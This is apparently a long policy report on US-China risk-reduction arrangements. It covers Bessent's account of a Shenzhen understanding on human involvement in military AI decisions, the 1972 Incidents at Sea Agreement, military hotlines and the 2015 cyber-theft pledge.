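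No Chinese official seems to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version. Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent gave it a military meaning. Or the presidents may have discussed weapons, and China preferred not to mention it. The American delegation at the UN weapons conference in Geneva that week said the leaders had discussed autonomous weapons, which supports the second explanation, but this is also an American claim. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Trump's remark about definitions suggests a short and general conversation. Either way, China had little reason to correct Bessent in public, because the principle was close to what Xi had been saying, it required nothing of China, and the two presidents were due to meet again in December.

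### Bessent's three phrases

These are the phrases from the CNBC interview, where "SI" is the administration's name for AI:

1. "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
2. "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first phrase is the broadest. It has no threshold, so it would apply to an AI system that chooses which truck to repair first as well as to one that chooses a target. But "involved" is a weak word that could mean a person makes the decision, approves it, watches it happen or reads about it afterwards. The phrase even implies that the AI makes the decision.

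The second phrase applies only to "major" actions but requires more of them. Since the Pentagon also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, a supervised attack might satisfy the first phrase and breach the second. China counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human takes part at any point, so under its definition the second phrase would forbid very little.

The third concerns only the start of an operation. A general who orders an invasion satisfies it, whatever the machines do afterward. Almost every major operation in history would satisfy a literal reading of it, because someone ordered each one.

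The first two phrases also apply only to AI, so they might not cover automated weapons that follow fixed rules. The 2024 nuclear statement avoids this gap.

Journalists have described the agreement differently based on the same interview. Frudd's report opens with human involvement in any military decision made by AI, while Mint's opens with a ban on autonomous major actions. Bessent was speaking live and probably did not choose each word with care, so there is good reason not to read too much into any one word. Still, nobody has published a more exact account.

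### Four cases

The table shows what each phrase would do if "involved" meant that a person takes part at the moment of the decision.

| Case | Phrase 1: any decision | Phrase 2: major actions | Phrase 3: launching an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles in automatic mode | Forbids, unless watching counts | Allows | Allows |
| A commander releases a drone swarm that picks its own targets | Forbids, unless the release counts | Forbids if the attack is major | Allows |
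| Software blocks a hacker and strikes back | Forbids both steps | Forbids only a major counterattack | Forbids only a major counterattack |
| An officer approves an AI-made target list in seconds | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The American directive exempts automatic ship defences from senior review, but the first phrase has no exemption. Read strictly, it would require sailors to approve each shot in the seconds available, which no navy would accept. Both governments would presumably answer that a sailor who watches the system is involved, but that answer would apply equally to an operator who watches an automatic attack on a city.

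The other two phrases don't restrict the ship's gun as long as shooting down a missile isn't "major". But even a defensive shot can have major consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Humans made the decision to fire. If "major" refers to consequences, nobody can be sure in advance that an automatic interception will fall below the threshold. If it refers to the scale of the action a commander has planned, the gun is exempt no matter how much harm a mistake causes.

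Suppose a commander sends a swarm of two hundred drones to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of coast. The drones divide the targets among themselves, and the enemy jams their radio link soon after release. The third phrase permits this, because the commander launched the attack. The second phrase forbids it under the American definition of autonomy, since an attack on a country's air defences is surely a major action. Under the Chinese definition, the commander's order might mean that the swarm does not count as autonomous. Under the first phrase, the answer depends on whether one human decision at the start covers the two hundred decisions the drones make later. The Pentagon's standard allows commanders to exercise their judgment before launch, so its lawyers would probably say that one decision is enough.

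The choice of phrase matters most for swarms, because both armed forces would want them in a war over Taiwan. An American officer who had heard only the third phrase could plan a swarm attack with a clear conscience, but one who had heard only the second would have to ask permission or redesign the attack.

An automated response to a cyberattack has two steps that should be considered separately. Software in a military network first detects an intruder and cuts off the infected computers within a second, then disables the server abroad from which the attack came. Read strictly, the first phrase would forbid even the disconnection, which is absurd because defenders routinely block traffic automatically. Bessent is very unlikely to have meant this, since he stressed in the same interview the need for a strong defence against AI-based attacks, and waiting for an officer's approval at each step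 would weaken that defence.

The counterattack is more dangerous. If the server belongs to another country's military command, that government may conclude that a war has begun, even though no one on the other side has decided anything. Of the four cases, this is the only one where the third phrase would forbid something, and only if the counterattack is big enough to count as a major operation. A government could still argue, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, that the officer who switched on the software months earlier was the human involved.

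The target list is probably the most common case in practice, and it most easily meets all three phrases. If an AI system ranks forty buildings and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, a human is involved, the AI can't fire by itself, and a human launches the strike. Both governments could therefore follow the understanding strictly without changing this practice.

A recent American incident shows that human involvement can achieve little by itself. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, retells a CNN report from September about a US patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship. The resulting report said that the ship was carrying nuclear material, and American forces prepared to stop and board it. People had been involved from the start, including the analyst who passed the error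 on. The boarding was prevented only because an officer checked where the information came from just before the forces acted, and found that AI had helped to write the report. Such a check takes time, access to the underlying evidence and some knowledge of how the software fails, and none of Bessent's phrases requires any of these.

### The form of the understanding

After the Lima meeting in 2024, both governments published the same English phrase on nuclear weapons in their readouts that day. The only source for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's interview, and VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. The Lima agreement also took more than a year to negotiate, while there is no sign that officials negotiated Bessent's wording with China beforehand.

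The leaders were able to produce a text that week when they wanted one. After meeting Xi alone, Trump joined him and Vladimir Putin for a three-way summit that ended in a joint "peace declaration". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published it, in versions that differed mainly in the order of the names. The declaration reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, and deals with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but it does not cover AI.

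Russia was obstructing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons at the time, which may explain that omission. It doesn't explain why Washington and Beijing published nothing of their own on the point. The simplest explanation is that they had not agreed on any wording.

### Whether it matters

The best argument for taking the understanding seriously is that norms have started from less, such as a line in one leader's speech. Ronald Reagan said in his 1984 State of the Union address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The United States and the Soviet Union repeated the sentence in a joint statement a year later, and three presidents endorsed it again in Shenzhen. A principle repeated often enough can shape what officers train for and what engineers think they may build, even if no court could enforce it.

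Few specialists have commented on the Shenzhen understanding itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agrees with its principle, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes "will happen repeatedly" until a catastrophic one forces a rethink. He also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how such an error could start, widen or prolong a war. Officials from the two countries could write such scenarios together without revealing much about their weapons, and could reasonably start with the four cases above.

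The understanding might also have some effect inside the United States. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Kelly could also now cite Trump's own Treasury secretary in support of the bills. The Pentagon would have more trouble explaining its new targeting doctrine, which states that it may have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

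However, neither government has accepted an obligation. Udinmwen notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement. Bessent has no authority over the armed forces, and there is no public sign that Trump or Xi has given their militaries an order on the subject. Even the written peace declaration is weak. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed its sentence on nuclear war but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." His criticism applies even more to the understanding on military decisions, which the two governments haven't written down.

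The second case is stronger for now, mainly because a norm needs words that both sides have used. If China fielded a weapon that started attacks by itself, American diplomats could quote Xi on keeping AI under human control in general, but they could quote only Bessent on military decisions. China can quote Bessent's broadest phrase against the Pentagon. The understanding in this form therefore puts slightly more pressure on the US government, which announced it and probably did not intend this effect.

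The two governments could put the understanding on the same footing as the Lima statement by including one sentence on it in both readouts of the presidents' December meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami. Han Lin of The Asia Group told CNN that the firm advises American clients to make any requests of Beijing soon, and called the G20 the last chance before conditions change. The second of the three phrases would be the most useful in a sentence on military AI, if officials could agree on what "autonomous" and "major" mean.

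## Rules for ships and aircraft, and military hotlines

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Unlike the understanding that Bessent described, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union gives officers rules to follow. It is still in force and covers how the two countries' warships and military aircraft behave when they meet on or over the high seas.

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, and their captains tried to scare each other off. Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea just after flying low past the aircraft carrier USS Essex. The Americans had not fired at it, but at a tenser time the Soviet government might have thought they had.

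Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, two months before that crash, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from the political limelight. The American Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

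The main rules are short enough for a captain to remember:

- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights onto their bridges, where the crew is steering.
- Ships must stay out of the other side's formations and must not manoeuvre in heavy traffic.
- A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
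- Aircraft must not simulate attacks, do aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

Ships also have to use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close to each other, and to warn the other side when submarines are exercising nearby. The signals are standard codes sent by flag, light or radio, so a Soviet captain could tell an American one what he was about to do even if neither spoke the other's language. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

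Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. In 1973, after the first meeting, the two countries added a protocol in which they promised not to simulate attacks on each other's civilian ships.

### How much it changed

It is hard to say how many incidents the agreement prevented. The usual evidence is a 1985 remark by John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Navy secretary, that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". There seem to be no good public yearly counts to check this against.

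The incidents didn't stop. In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and complained of six Soviet breaches in eight days. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) mentions two more incidents later that month.

Some of the decline probably had other causes. The agreement came during détente, when both governments wanted calmer relations. By 1980 the Soviet navy was concentrating on protecting its missile submarines close to home, so some of its ships may have met American forces less often. But Lehman still saw improvement in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again, so détente can't be the whole explanation.

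Lehman's account of how complaints worked is better evidence than his comparison with the 1960s. He said in 1983 that when some type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet Union and had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement with it. Twelve NATO countries, including the United States, eventually signed an agreement of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

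The agreement probably deserves a good part of the credit, then, though nobody can put a number on it.

### Why the two navies could agree

The agreement limited behaviour, and neither country gave up any ships or weapons. Each could still follow the other's ships from a safer distance. Admirals who accepted the rules could no longer use near misses to frighten the other side, but their own crews were safer.

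Sailors could also see breaches for themselves. If a Soviet destroyer cut through an American formation, hundreds of people watched and someone could photograph it, so neither side needed inspectors or access to the other's bases. This kind of verification is the hardest part of the agreement to apply to autonomous weapons, because nobody can inspect their software from a ship's deck.

The navies ran the agreement themselves, which protected it from the wider US-Soviet dispute. The 1980 annual review was due in Moscow in May, less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and only weeks after the Harlan County complaints. The head of the US Navy considered postponing it, but the Americans went. According to Winkler, a Pentagon legal adviser named Cifrino had objected that if they postponed, the Soviets could call the agreement broken and demand a new negotiation, and that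 the review was where the United States was supposed to seek redress for violations.

The Americans showed their displeasure over Afghanistan by refusing the lavish outings that usually came with the meeting. Their Soviet hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. A Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took the delegation to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks remained cordial, and cutting the entertainment let Washington punish Moscow a little without losing the meeting.

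The rules apply on the high seas and don't settle who has a right to be where, a limit that matters for China. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships, USS Yorktown and USS Caron, off Crimea, in waters that Moscow considered its own. The Americans had gone there to assert a right of passage. Better signals would not have helped, since both sides knew what the other was doing.

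### The American and Chinese versions

Most of the dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces resemble the one off Crimea. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that American and Soviet forces met all over the world, while nearly all the worrying encounters with China happen close to its coast or to areas it claims. The Soviets had as much to gain from safe conduct as the Americans did, but China would mostly be making it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate where it doesn't want them.

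The two defence ministries signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. According to the full title given by FAS, it established "a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety". Officers would meet to discuss safety, but unlike the 1972 agreement, it set no rules on how close pilots could fly.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3, a propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew landed their damaged aircraft on Hainan without permission, and China held all 24 of them for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The United States complained of reckless flying in international airspace, while China objected to the spy plane being there at all.

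The two countries did not agree on rules of conduct until 2014, when they signed two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and the other on behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. In September 2015 they added an annex on encounters between aircraft. Under the annex, crews should keep a safe distance and avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures, among other things. Together these rules cover most of what the 1972 agreement covers, but they are not legally binding and came more than forty years later.

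The maritime talks have also been easier to interrupt than the Soviet ones were in 1980. China suspended them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the maritime group met in Honolulu in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to VOV World. Many near misses occurred during the more than two years in which the officers responsible for discussing them didn't meet.

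### The record of intercepts

Fighters routinely intercept foreign military aircraft, flying up to them to identify or escort them. An intercept becomes dangerous if the fighter comes too close or tries to drive the other aircraft away. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) lists more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon official responsible for the region, said this was more than in the whole previous decade, in remarks republished by the 315th Airlift Wing. Some Chinese pilots fired flares, and one came within three metres of an American aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

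Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the total was about 300 including incidents involving allies and partners, and that the Pentagon keeps its exact test for a "risky" intercept secret. Outsiders therefore can't check the count, and China doesn't seem to have published one. A change in the test alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump, and the Pentagon supported its count with photographs and video of some of the incidents.

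The number has since fallen. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says the high level of intercepts against American aircraft "appears lessened in 2024" but gives no figure. Newsmax's *Chinese Fighters Flew Risky Maneuvers Near Taiwan Jets* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, also describes a significant reduction for American aircraft.

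Other countries' crews have still had dangerous encounters with Chinese aircraft. A Chinese fighter dropped flares across the path of an Australian naval helicopter in May 2024, and another came within 15 metres of a Philippine government aircraft that August. In December 2025, Chinese aircraft locked their weapons radar onto Japanese aircraft, and a Chinese pilot fired flares at a Taiwanese F-16.

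The most likely explanation for this pattern is that leaders in Beijing decided to ease the pressure on Americans, probably around the time of the Woodside summit, and the pilots followed orders. The rules of 2014 and 2015 can't explain it by themselves, because they applied both when the intercepts rose and when they fell. The break in the talks didn't cause the rise, which began in the autumn of 2021, before the last meeting and well before Pelosi's trip. Chinese pilots haven't simply become more careful either, because they still fly dangerously near Japanese and Philippine aircraft. The rules may have helped by giving the pilots a standard to go back to, and the meetings may have helped by identifying encounters that nobody had ordered.

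The maritime group met on schedule in 2026, in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai, the two sides also held their annual meeting, reviewed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027. China again objected to the American presence in its statement on the May session, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

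Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* cites the maritime talks as proof that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. That is fair for the period since 2024, but the talks look less durable over the period since 1998. They were also narrow and useful in 2022, when China stopped them over an issue unrelated to safety at sea.

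### The line between Washington and Moscow

A rule helps a captain who has time to follow it. Hotlines are for the moment after something has gone wrong.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct line in 1963, after finding ordinary diplomatic messages far too slow during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a messenger collected the embassy's telegrams and the staff could only pray he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way to the Western Union office. Ruhl (2024) retells the story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

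The Washington-Moscow hotline, popularly known as the red telephone, was a text link between teleprinters. Its designers preferred writing because it gave each side time to read a message carefully and consider the answer. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken as hostile, according to The Watch. A 1971 agreement designated it for reporting nuclear accidents. The two governments used it dozens of times during the Cold War, and an offshoot still operates.

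Washington and Moscow have kept communicating even during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 American officials told Moscow about Biden's visit to Kyiv shortly before it took place. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* contrasts this working channel with China's behaviour the same month.

### The lines to Beijing and the balloon

The United States and China have several hotlines. They agreed on one between their presidents in April 1998, a defence telephone link in February 2008, and a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. The defence link gained video in 2015.

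Calls on all of these hotlines have to be arranged in advance. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes the procedure: one side asks to talk, the other agrees, officials schedule the call, and then the principals speak. Each stage needs approval, and the receiving side has 48 hours to respond to the request. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* likewise reports that the defence link needs 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless for the fast-moving events that the new AI incident channel is meant for.

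*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) has a table of the cases in which Americans tried to reach China during a crisis, including some calls that weren't made on a hotline.

| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
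| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges US radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Chinese officers fear an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

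The balloon is the best-known of these. It drifted across the United States for several days before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, then asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the defence link, which American officials had understood to be for this kind of event. Wei declined, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Ratner told a Senate hearing days later that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military was "really dangerous", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023).

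The refusal was alarming because it suggested a habit, but it created little immediate danger, since the balloon was already in the sea and no forces were facing each other. A refusal in the hour after two aircraft collided near Taiwan would be much worse, though the balloon incident doesn't prove that China would refuse then. The 12 hours in 2001 are probably the more worrying precedent, because a pilot was missing and China was holding an American crew.

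### Why Chinese officers do not answer

Carla Freeman, who directs the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, and her co-author Alison McFarland offer an explanation based on how the Chinese system works. An American commander may decide many things on the spot, but in China authority and information flow down from the top, and an official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, a process that "may take days if not longer".

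That makes it fairly rational for an officer not to answer the phone. He gains nothing by answering and saying something harmless, and he may lose his career if he says something his leaders later contradict.

But Freeman and McFarland also give reasons why China's leaders themselves may not want a call. Chinese strategists often see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring conversation would give up that chance. They also suspect that hotlines encourage Americans to fly and sail too close to China by protecting them from the consequences, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Wang Xue, a Nanjing University scholar quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication" to show resolve and apply pressure.

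Better procedures might help if officers can't answer a call, but even the best equipment won't help if leaders refuse to. Refusal seems the more likely reason in the balloon case, since the defence minister turned down the call and his ministry defended the decision in public.

Chinese and Indian battalion and brigade commanders have at least six hotlines along their disputed border. According to the Jamestown Foundation, these are the only Chinese military lines that work without the 48-hour procedure. So even fairly junior Chinese officers can talk to a rival at once if their leaders have authorised it in advance. The leaders had good reason to do so there, because Chinese and Indian soldiers stand close together and have killed each other in brawls. China's leaders have apparently not seen the same need with the Americans.

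In the autumn of 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. Unofficial contacts between retired officers and scholars had helped alert the Pentagon to this fear. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart on the defence link and reportedly told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." The Chinese took this call because they wanted to know what he had to say. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing engages when it takes the risk of escalation seriously and stays silent when it sees no immediate threat.

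The best reply to Freeman's doubts is that even if Chinese leaders need two days to decide, they then need a fast and trusted way to communicate the decision. It's better to have the line, interpreters and contacts ready than to look for them during a crisis. Such a channel might prevent retaliation planned for the third day, even though it would not stop a mistake in the first hour.

Ruhl goes further and treats China's record of ignoring calls as a reason to invest more in hotlines, so that both sides get used to them. But Washington and Moscow developed that habit after nearly going to war over Cuba, and it is doubtful that routine calls alone would have the same effect. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* warns that one more line would create false hope of settling disputes faster in a crisis. That is a good argument against relying on the line but a weaker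 one against having it, since a government that knows its calls may go unanswered can plan for that.

The Chinese objection about seatbelts is difficult to test. American aircraft flew along China's coast long before the two countries had a defence hotline, and they kept flying there when Beijing wasn't answering it, so the hotline can't be the reason they continue.

The most practical proposal is to return to written messages. Ruhl has suggested a text link that lets the receiver confirm a message has arrived without replying to it, and Freeman and McFarland support the idea. A Chinese duty officer could press a button to acknowledge a warning without speaking for China, and his superiors could read its exact words before deciding what to do. This would address the officer's fear for his career, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a leader who wants to keep Washington uncertain.

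The two militaries' working group on crisis communication could take up such questions. It first met in October 2020, by video, according to a Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020). China counts the group's meeting in Washington in early November 2026 as its fourth. The Pentagon said afterwards that the delegations discussed extra channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*.

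The memorandum on crisis communication that China announced after the September summit is meant to put some of this in writing. The American readouts did not mention it, and in early December it was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), which carries a South China Morning Post report, attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. At least part of the delay therefore seems, unusually, to come from Washington.

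## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft

An earlier US-China working group on a disputed digital technology, cybersecurity, first met in July 2013, and China suspended it ten months later. In September 2015 the two presidents nevertheless promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Chinese intrusions into American companies had already fallen substantially by then and stayed low for a while, but in 2018 the US government said the theft was growing.

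### The working group and its suspension

Secretary of State John Kerry announced the US-China cybersecurity working group in Beijing in April 2013, according to SecurityWeek's *China, US to Set up Cybersecurity Working Group*. Two months earlier, the American security company Mandiant had published a report that traced a hacking team it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army and blamed the team for years of theft from companies. China denied such accusations. Its foreign minister told Kerry that China opposed all hacking, and Beijing presented itself as the victim of large-scale US attacks, according to a database of exchanges kept by the University of Southern California.

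Senior civilian and military officials held the first meeting in Washington on 8 July. They discussed espionage, the theft of intellectual property and norms for state behaviour online, and planned to meet again by the end of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). An American official said both sides had made "practical proposals", but neither government published them.

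The timing was bad for the Americans. In June Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had revealed American hacking of Tsinghua University and other Chinese targets, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought would help Beijing deflect complaints. US officials answered that American surveillance and Chinese industrial espionage were "apples and oranges", because every state spies for its own security, but stealing a company's designs to give to a competitor is different. China did not publicly accept this distinction for another two years.

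On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking into six American organisations. The officers allegedly stole trade secrets that could help Chinese state-owned companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. The department had never charged state-sponsored hackers before, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* calls the case the most direct confrontation up to then over Chinese government hacking. The officers were in China, so a trial was very unlikely.

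The same day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Qin Gang, called the charges fabricated. He said the Chinese military had never taken part in such theft and accused the United States of hacking Chinese companies, universities and government departments. Qin then suspended the working group, blaming an American "lack of sincerity", according to the ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). The group doesn't seem to have met again.

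China broke off the working group's talks in 2014 over cyber theft, the group's own subject, whereas it broke off military talks in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan. The group's narrow focus therefore didn't protect it. Ten months of talks hadn't stopped the theft, so American prosecutors had no obvious reason to delay charges, and the talks had produced nothing that China would miss. The AI Dialogue could run into the same problem, because Washington already accuses a Chinese company of copying American models, and criminal charges over that might well end the dialogue.

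The suspension also affected military talks for longer than civilian ones. The two governments were discussing cybercrime again at a high level within sixteen months. But Segal (2017) reports in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* that at a semi-official meeting in November 2017, the Chinese side still would not discuss military cyber operations. The US military wanted to start with a "gentle agenda" of objectives and missions. Segal, who took part, thought the Chinese were still angry about the indictment of the five officers.

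### The threat of sanctions

The 2015 agreement came out of an American threat to impose sanctions. In April President Obama signed an executive order that allowed the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers and of those who profited from their work. In June American officials blamed China for a huge intrusion at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the files of federal employees. On 30 August The Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and people for using stolen trade secrets.

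Xi was due in Washington less than four weeks later. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello 2016) suggests that the leak was timed to force the issue before he arrived. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, had gone to Beijing in late August and apparently warned that inaction would spoil the visit. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, head of the Communist Party's domestic security commission, to Washington as a special envoy.

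Meng stayed from 9 to 12 September and met Rice, Kerry, the director of the FBI and the secretary of homeland security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015) reports that people called the talks "ugly". The talks ended with an all-night session and what an unnamed American official called "substantial agreement", and the White House put the sanctions on hold so they would not overshadow the visit, according to Fortune (2015).

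Meng, an envoy with the authority to commit Xi, settled in four days what the working group had not in ten months. Unlike the working group, he also had a deadline and faced known consequences if he failed. A group of officials can write procedures, but it probably can't get a government to give up something it values unless the country's leaders have already decided to.

### One sentence in two lists

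On 25 September Obama and Xi announced at the White House that their governments had agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property, such as trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to businesses. There was no treaty, but the commitment appears word for word in both the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and item 48 of 49 in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The two lists otherwise differ a good deal.

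The promise covers only theft, so it does not forbid breaking into a network to look around or cause damage. It also covers only what governments do or "knowingly support". Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama said he understood.

The last part, about intent, limits the promise most. Either government may still steal anything for national security reasons. The promise did not cover the OPM intrusion, probably the most damaging of that year, because personnel files help a spy agency and not a company. American agencies could also continue their own spying, which suited Washington. Glaser and Vitello mention a further pledge not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but neither government's list includes one.

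If hackers copy the plans of a fighter aircraft from an American manufacturer for the Chinese air force, this is ordinary military espionage and the promise allows it. The promise forbids stealing the same plans to help a state-owned company build a better airliner to sell abroad. The hackers may do the same thing in both cases, and the victim can't see who reads the files afterwards. The China Story points out that the two governments didn't define the difference between commercial and security espionage, and that Chinese definitions of national security are broad enough to cover whole industries.

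It is therefore hard to prove that someone has broken a promise that depends on the purpose of an act. The 1972 rules for warships avoid this problem because a captain who simulates an attack breaks them regardless of his intent. A ban on autonomous weapons "intended" to attack without human approval would have the same weakness as the 2015 sentence, while a rule about what operators must do before an attack would at least describe an act.

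China had always said it did not steal trade secrets, but Xi still made a concession by accepting the American distinction between spying for commercial gain and spying for national security. Some Chinese analysts criticised this in private. American officials could now quote the Chinese government's own published words when they complained. In November the G20 leaders endorsed the same norm, though they said only that countries "should" follow it.

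In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama asked whether words would be "followed by actions" and said he could still use sanctions for past or future theft.

### The dialogue and its hotline

To carry out the promise, the presidents set up a dialogue between ministers, to be held twice a year. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side. The police, the security services and the internet regulator took part. The Chinese delegation at the first meeting, in December 2015, included no one from the People's Liberation Army, although the officers under indictment belonged to it and the 2013 working group had included soldiers.

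At that meeting the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how fast the other side should answer, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials practised with invented scenarios in April 2016. By the third meeting, in December 2016, the two sides had a running status report on criminal cases and plans to exchange malware samples.

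The hotline took longer. The presidents promised it in September 2015, but the ministers settled its scope and procedures only in June 2016, in the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), and welcomed its launch that December. At the same pace, the AI incident channel would open around the end of 2027. The hotline originally had the modest purpose of raising problems with the handling of a request, for example if American police had asked for server records and got no reply. There seem to be no public figures on how often anyone used it.

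The dialogue's job was to review whether each side answered the other's requests quickly and well. Its two American chairs had called it a means of ensuring that both sides kept their commitments, according to the Department of Justice, but nobody in it could establish whether a government was stealing trade secrets. Much of the cooperation was on child pornography, email fraud and the online sale of guns, on which the two governments did not disagree. That work was worth doing, but it is little evidence of whether they kept the promise on trade secrets.

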